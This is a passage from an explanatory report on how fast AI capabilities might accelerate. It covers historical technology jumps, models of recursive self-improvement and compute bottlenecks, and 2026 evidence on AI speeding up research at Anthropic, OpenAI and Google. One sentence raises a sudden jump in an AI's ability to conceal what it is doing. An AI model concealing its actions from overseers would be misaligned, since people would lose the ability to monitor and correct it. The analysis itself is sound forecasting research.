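| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
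| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, about a third, contain at least one jump of this size that stands out clearly from the earlier data. But the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so a third is closer to an upper limit for similar technologies than to an estimate. The size of a jump also depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. Naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if ships in general were following the same curve, the *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13. Forecasters who expect AI progress to accelerate must also choose which curve to extrapolate.

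Some of the findings support Christiano, who would expect quantities that people care about less directly to jump more often. Sixteen of the trends describe features of a product that are desirable but not its main purpose, such as a ship's size. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Nuclear weapons were a vast jump in energy per unit of weight but not clearly in destruction per dollar. In a comment on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader objects that the cost comparison leaves out what made the bomb important, which is that nuclear explosives hold about a million times as much energy as chemical ones. A jump in a single feature can matter a great deal if the feature is decisive in war, or if it is an AI's ability to conceal what it is doing.

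The study found no jump of more than ten years ahead of trend in AI, either in the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 or in image recognition with AlexNet, the 2012 program that brought neural networks to prominence. However, ten years is a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. If AI's abilities double every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold improvement, and a three-year jump, which the study would not count, is an eightfold one. The historical base rate can suggest that a leap of centuries is unlikely, but it provides little evidence about the smaller leaps that would be enough to overwhelm a ministry.

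Transatlantic flight shows how steady improvement can lead to a sudden result. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further each year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When that happened in 1919, the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed at once, and the crossing became about four times as fast. Someone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this. The jump in speed from missiles was also predictable, because anything that coasts unpowered across an ocean has to travel extremely fast.

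Grace also noticed that jumps often coincide with a sharp, lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had such changes, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. If that pattern holds, a surprising advance in AI is a reason to expect more such advances soon.

### Mathematics as a recent test

When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version by September 2026. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

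AI Impacts' method can't classify the rise in the Tier 4 score as a jump or as ordinary growth, because the benchmark has no earlier trend to compare it with. Smooth growth could have produced the rise without a sudden discovery, though there could still have been one. If the odds of solving a problem rose by about 60 percent every month, the score would have been below 1 percent four months before the launch, 5 percent at the launch, 48 percent six months later and 94 percent after a year. Any test scored from 0 to 100 will show this pattern if its problems are of similar difficulty and AI improves quickly.

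Proofs also create a threshold, because a single wrong step can ruin one. An AI that can't correct its mistakes and gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete fewer than 1 percent of 500-step proofs. At 99.9 percent it will complete 61 percent, and at 99.99 percent it will complete 95 percent. The Riemann hypothesis could therefore go from unproved to proved in a day, even if the reliability needed to prove it had built up gradually.

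An AI can also become useful suddenly. Suppose a mathematician needs 20 hours to solve a certain kind of problem and two hours to check an AI's attempt. An AI that is right 5 percent of the time wastes her time, because she will spend an average of 40 hours checking attempts to get one correct answer. At 20 percent, she will spend only ten. The AI becomes worth using when it passes 10 percent, and the threshold would be lower if a computer did the checking. Few other kinds of work are as easy to check as a proof, so mathematics is probably an early case rather than a typical one.

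The mathematical record supports Christiano on premise 1. AI that could solve a few of the Tier 4 problems came before AI that could solve nearly all of them, and both came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The record supports him less on speed. In the 2021 chat, he thought AI would probably pass slowly through the human range on many tasks, whereas he took Yudkowsky's view to imply a quick passage from much worse than humans to much better. AI went from solving a few Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months. Progress on another test, described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, took about two years. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and by 2025 they outscored people with PhDs.

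### How much earlier the weaker AI comes

A weaker predecessor helps institutions only if it comes early enough, and smooth progress doesn't guarantee that. If AI's capabilities double every year, an AI half as capable as the best one is a year older. If they grow tenfold a year, it is less than four months older, and if they grow a hundredfold, less than two. Progress is equally smooth in all three cases. Yudkowsky makes this point by remarking that *Homo erectus* was a slightly worse human. He would accept that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, but he thinks the gap could be five days instead of five years.

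Cotra suggested during the 2021 discussions that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than they seemed to. Christiano thought a two-year explosion likely and ruled out a two-hour one, while Yudkowsky considered anything in between possible. They disagreed more about how much earlier systems would already have changed the world. Christiano's alarm in 2026 is therefore compatible with his belief in continuity.

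Premise 1 also leaves open who gets to use the weaker AI. Yudkowsky expects the most advanced prototypes to be well ahead of anything on sale. Even smooth improvement can seem abrupt to buyers who upgrade infrequently. If a hospital replaced its AI system every three years, each new system would be eight times as capable as the last if capability doubled every year, and a thousand times as capable if it grew tenfold every year.

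## Whether AI that does AI research would set off runaway progress

Premise 2 of the gradual case assumes that much stronger AI will not follow weaker AI within months. The main reason to doubt this is that AI may soon do the research that produces better AI. Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if its multiplication factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Economists have worked out what the equivalent number would be for AI research, and several groups have tried to measure it.

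### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design one better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good assumed this step could be repeated, with each AI building the next. The gain from each step could still shrink. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something it needs.

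Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, called the expected runaway progress the Singularity in a 1993 essay. He predicted that it would come between 2005 and 2030, according to Noahpinion. He thought governments could not prevent it even if they were terrified of it, because automation gives such a large competitive advantage that anyone who held back would be overtaken.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. While people do the work, optimisation power grows only as fast as companies hire. Once the system does most of the work itself, each improvement also adds to the effort going into the next one.

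If optimisation power grows in step with intelligence, the pace of progress depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel, so intelligence rises by the same amount each year and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If it falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. Nobody has a unit for recalcitrance, so the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is hard to test. Later models replace intelligence with the efficiency of AI software, which is easier to measure.

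### A model with fixed hardware

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and has handed all its research to AI. Let *A* be the level of its software. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the research effort, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double the quality of the algorithms.

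With *r* = 1.4, total effort has to grow 1.64-fold for each doubling of *A*, so each doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the last. But twice as many researchers are now doing that work, so it takes 0.82 times as long. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the last, and therefore 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

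The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Growth becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 26.7 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 37.7 months | 55.0 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 1 month | 28.8 months | 33.4 months |
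| 1.9 | 0.72 | 10 days | 20.6 months | 21.4 months |

When *r* is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. For *r* = 1.4, they take 6 months, 4.9 months, 4.0 months and so on, for a total of about 33 months.

No real technology improves infinitely, so the model must fail before that date. Chips can run only so fast, and some problems must be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are. Eventually *r* has to drop below 1, but nobody knows how much software can improve before then. If *r* stayed at 1.4 for ten doublings, software would become a thousand times as efficient in under two and a half years, compared with five years at a steady pace.

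The model also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. In practice, a company has to train a new system before it can help, and large training runs can take three months or more. In the *r* = 1.4 case, doublings take less than three months from about month 18 onwards. Ord calls the time taken by each loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite at a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If generations took three months each and brought gains of twofold, fourfold and sixteenfold, software would be 128 times as efficient after nine months. For a government trying to keep up, the difference between this and a mathematical runaway would hardly matter.

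### Estimates of *r*

The most cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the true value could easily be below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting everyone who had published in a subfield, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields.

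These figures could also be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, developers might soon run out of such improvements. But most estimates leave out gains that developers make after the main training run, for example by giving a model better tools, and including them would raise *r*.

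Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could keep progress accelerating at about 50 percent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that AI researchers disagree about whether recursive improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion.

An *r* above 1 is possible even when research is getting harder. Computer chips are the standard example of diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet at one doubling every two years, density doubled about 20 times over some four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times. On those figures,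 *r* was about five. Chip progress didn't run away, because denser chips did not replace the researchers.

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but it is not enough to determine how quickly. Chan and colleagues use an *r* of about 1.4, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for different subfields, and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

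Their doublings shorten faster than those in the table because of a second number, λ, which describes how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. The table assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Chan and colleagues use an average λ that implies progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own warning that additional researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were half as large and *r* the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

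λ matters because the new workforce would consist mostly of copies working in parallel. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. An AI produces around 500,000 of them on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so expert-level AI would give the company the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million allowing for uncertainty. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that numbers like these are misleading. In the experiments he reviews, running many agents together solves problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

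### Whether computing power would run short

AI research depends on experiments that need chips. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on the final training runs for its products. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold, they would all be competing for the same chips.

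The elasticity of substitution, or σ, measures how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is 0, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Hiring more drivers doesn't help if every bus is on the road. When σ is 1 or more, enough researchers can make up for any shortage, perhaps by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra researchers help only up to a limit.

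The ceiling depends heavily on σ. If researchers and chips carry equal weight, unlimited research labour multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. Getting close to the ceiling also takes a lot of labour. With σ at 0.8, ten times as many researchers produce 2.7 times as much, and a thousand times as many produce about eight times as much. Each further improvement in software therefore adds less to research than the one before, and an acceleration that began with *r* well above 1 could fade within a few doublings.

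Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, researchers and chips are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. In the alternative model, which accounts for experiments growing along with the leading models, σ is about 0 and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. Limited data, especially on wages and on computing power used for research, make it hard to choose between the two estimates.

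The disagreement is about whether small experiments can reveal what will work in large models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) responds to the worry that a shortage of chips would slow research by noting that better algorithms have always reduced the computing power experiments need. That works if the experiments stay the same size, since a test that once needed a thousand chips might need a hundred after a tenfold improvement. But if a useful test must use, say, a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run, it will still need a tenth after the improvement, because the company will use its better algorithms to train a stronger model on the same chips. Researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and automated researchers might get better at this.

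An experiment could settle much of the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare the results. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

The world's stock of AI computing power is also growing, recently by about 3.3-fold a year, and Forethought describes two further loops in which AI designs better chips and, with robots, builds more of them. These loops are slower than the software loop because manufacturing and construction take years. Davidson's 2023 model covers both hardware and software. In it, more computing power and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the research, which then produces both more quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The AI Explosion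 Might Never Happen* summarises one of the model's main assumptions: AI will contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributes as much to the rest of the economy. The acceleration therefore starts before AI can do everything, which is a large part of why AI's help shortens the takeoff so much in Davidson's estimate.

### Work that AI cannot do

A few tasks that only people can do would also slow the loop. If these tasks took up a tenth of all research time, and people had to finish them before other work could begin, making everything else instantaneous would speed up research only tenfold. More copies of the same AI wouldn't raise that limit, but an AI that could do nine-tenths of the remaining human work would raise it to a hundredfold.

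*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this difference. In the model, better technology makes AI cheaper to run and shrinks the share of research that only people can do. A company can then run more automated researchers and give them more of the work. The *r* model covers only the drop in running costs, since it starts when AI already does all the research. That omission matters for judging progress in 2026, when companies are still automating one part of research after another.

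Partial automation can produce temporary bursts of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system in which two necessary processes each use half the computing power. If AI reduces one process's share to almost nothing, the system becomes twice as efficient, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. The possible gains from some improvements are also limited. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

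### Whether AI has to learn on the job

The need for data could slow the loop. Much of what a good nurse, judge or procurement officer knows is not written down. An AI may be able to learn it only by doing the work and seeing the results, which would require hospitals and courts to let it in. If so, developers could not build the most powerful AI until institutions had integrated weaker AI, because training it would require the data from that work.

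Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of existing text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate good work to an AI that is already better at the job than they are.

The reply is that in some fields AI can generate its own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains how this works in mathematics, where checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. An AI can generate many problems and attempted solutions, keep those that pass the check, and train its successor on them. Developers also build virtual environments where an AI can practise a task and earn points for good results. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of such training.

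AI research may be a field where feedback comes quickly. An automated researcher can change a training method, measure whether the new model is better, and learn from the result without waiting for a hospital or a court. Patel, whose argument Noahpinion quotes, therefore expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much in a week.

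But some research results are much easier to check than others. An AI can find out within minutes whether code runs faster, but finding out whether a new model design works at full scale may take a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with the first kind of research, where it may soon exhaust the easy gains. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress makes better use of the data that developers already have, and Beren Millidge, who argues instead that most of it is progress in the data itself.

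Even if AI research enters a runaway feedback loop, AI's other abilities might improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. An AI company could make a decade's progress in software and mathematics within a year while its hospital product improved only a little because the company lacked patient data. The hospital would then have longer to adapt than people might expect from the headlines.

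This protection could disappear suddenly. The research loop might produce an algorithm that learns a new job from very few examples, as a capable new employee does. Transformer describes this as a central step in the fast-takeoff scenario. After months of training on mostly synthetic data, the AI would need only a small amount of real work to become superhuman at a job. Integration would still help it learn, but the learning would no longer take years. The historical estimates of *r* provide little evidence about whether such an algorithm is within reach, because that depends on future discoveries.

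### The arguments of 2026

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI eventually to do research autonomously, and he already sees narrow superintelligence in fields such as formal mathematics. But he thinks even a fully automated laboratory would face diminishing returns at every step, and he doubts it could reach runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. He argues this partly on the grounds that AI at OpenAI still reliably completes only short research tasks.

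In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), as summarised by Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. How much less likely depends on how fast the difficulty rises. Chip research also became steadily more expensive, but its returns were still far above the level at which a fully automated loop would accelerate.

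Cunningham and colleagues offer a more direct test, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, the loop keeps progress accelerating if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

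The observed gain appears to be smaller than 15 percent per point. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. AI had brought no clear productivity gain at the start of that period, but Anthropic's engineers reported that a Claude model from spring 2026 made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

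By this calculation the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Naam's estimate puts it much further from the threshold. The difference may come from the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. If Naam's estimate of a five to ten times shortfall describes the same loop, it would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points.

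The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. It rests on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent gain. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that the loop is already strong enough, although Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that it is not.

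They also think the loop has been getting stronger, since recent models have helped researchers far more than earlier ones did. A 9 percent average over the whole period could include a much larger gain from the latest models. METR later took a measurement at Anthropic and attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI, which is consistent with this. Naam's and Cunningham's estimates both describe the loop at one moment, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how quickly it is strengthening.

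Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group calls the evidence preliminary and mixed, and allows that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. They conclude that governments should prepare for an explosion before knowing whether one is coming.

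They want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, which would help estimate both *r* and σ. They also want emergency plans and legal safeguards in place beforehand, because these can take years to set up. The *r* = 1.4 example shows how dangerous it could be to wait for clear evidence. Progress doubles in speed after about 17 months, and a government that started preparing only then would have another 17 months before the model's growth became infinite.

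## What evidence from inside AI companies shows

AI companies use stronger models internally than they sell, so outsiders usually get late evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research. But in 2026, Anthropic opened much of its internal data to METR, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI completes their own research tasks. The Anthropic data suggest that AI is already speeding up AI progress considerably, but the task data suggest that it is still a long way from doing the research without people.

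### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. For the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of staffing and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and had the right to redact anything non-public before publication. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models and the tokens to run them.

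The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and thinks overall that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

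METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than 1.9 times. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

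METR found no shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This bears on the dispute about whether a fixed stock of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. But METR changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting that view.

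Even if progress accelerated no further, the doubling would shorten the interval in premise 2. A hospital that replaces its AI system every three years would go through what used to be six years of progress between one system and the next.

### How solid the doubling is

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. One reason for the lower figure may be that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to this catching up. A company that is behind can advance quickly by doing what has already worked for its rivals, but it loses that advantage once it catches up.

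OpenAI's progress also looks steadier. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but OpenAI's figure is only about a sixth higher, far less than a doubling.

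The most recent evidence from Anthropic comes from models that outsiders can't test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October, and even a few points at the end of a trend can change its slope a lot.

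METR gives other reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. METR says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

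The economists Garicano and Imas think that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their view and METR's finding could both be correct, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause. A company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Spending on agents is hard to classify because agents are both a research input and the means by which AI speeds up research.

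Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should for a question this important. The redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

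### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to the Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these reports very weak evidence, partly because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought. One person's gain also may not speed up the company, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for a colleague to decide what to try next.

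People are also bad at judging their own productivity. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. The result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. In a February 2026 update, METR said its newer estimate was probably a lower bound, because developers were leaving out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. But the trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, it gave such difficulties as one reason for putting little weight on an earlier survey of the company's staff. It also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

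Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a gain of about ten is still plausible. She works backwards from METR's finding that the pace of overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

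She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra arrives at roughly ten, but warns that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

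That figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but it depends heavily on assuming a square root. If labour matters twice as much as computing power, research speed rises with labour to the power of two-thirds. Doubling or tripling the speed would then take only 2.8 or 5.2 times the labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value their AI agents much less. The company's November report, *Research acceleration*, describes a survey of 101 of them. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7. In Cotra's model, that makes research only 1.3 times as fast. When OpenAI asked about computing power instead, the median answer was 30 percent, which implies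 a speed-up of about 1.2 times in the same model. Researchers may have been reluctant to name a figure that would remove most of their colleagues, and OpenAI's agents may be less useful than Anthropic's internal ones. Neither explanation easily accounts for the gap between 1.7 and 12.

Another estimate is based on the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

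The size of the gain determines the strength of the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues' method put the loop at a little over half the strength it needs to keep accelerating, based on a fourfold gain over 16 points of the capabilities index. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would put it at less than a third of the required strength, and a tenfold gain would put it just above that threshold. Cotra's estimate applies to later models with higher scores, so it doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, but plausible estimates of the loop's strength fall on both sides of it.

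### Tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The table gives its figures for two groups. The rows for 50 and 80 percent success are rough estimates from fitting a standard S-shaped curve to those figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
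| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length of task with 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Length of task with 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The agents' success also depends on the task. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that are hard for people to correct. Specialists at OpenAI said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

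Use of the agents is growing much faster than their success rates. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at public prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. iXBT reports that agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, up from half a workday previously.

Naam thinks these figures undermine the forecasts of a fast takeoff. He calculates that the research tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time are only about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment in AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

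The benchmark estimates use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR has tested only some models, so forecasters often infer the horizon from a model's ECI score, assuming that it doubles with every five-point increase. METR's results are very uncertain for the strongest models because they solve most of its tasks. Understanding AI reports that the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

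Part of the gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would need. METR recognised that someone who already knows the field could be up to ten times faster, and people at OpenAI and Google mostly work in fields they know. If this explains a full factor of ten, a three- to fourfold gap remains.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from different standards of success. Benchmark tasks have to be ones a computer can mark, while a researcher can reject working code because it is confusing or solves the wrong problem. When METR ran an AI agent on real software tasks from its 2025 trial, the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

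The benchmark also stays the same from month to month, whereas researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved. The success rates would understate the improvement if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the kinds of task at which agents fail.

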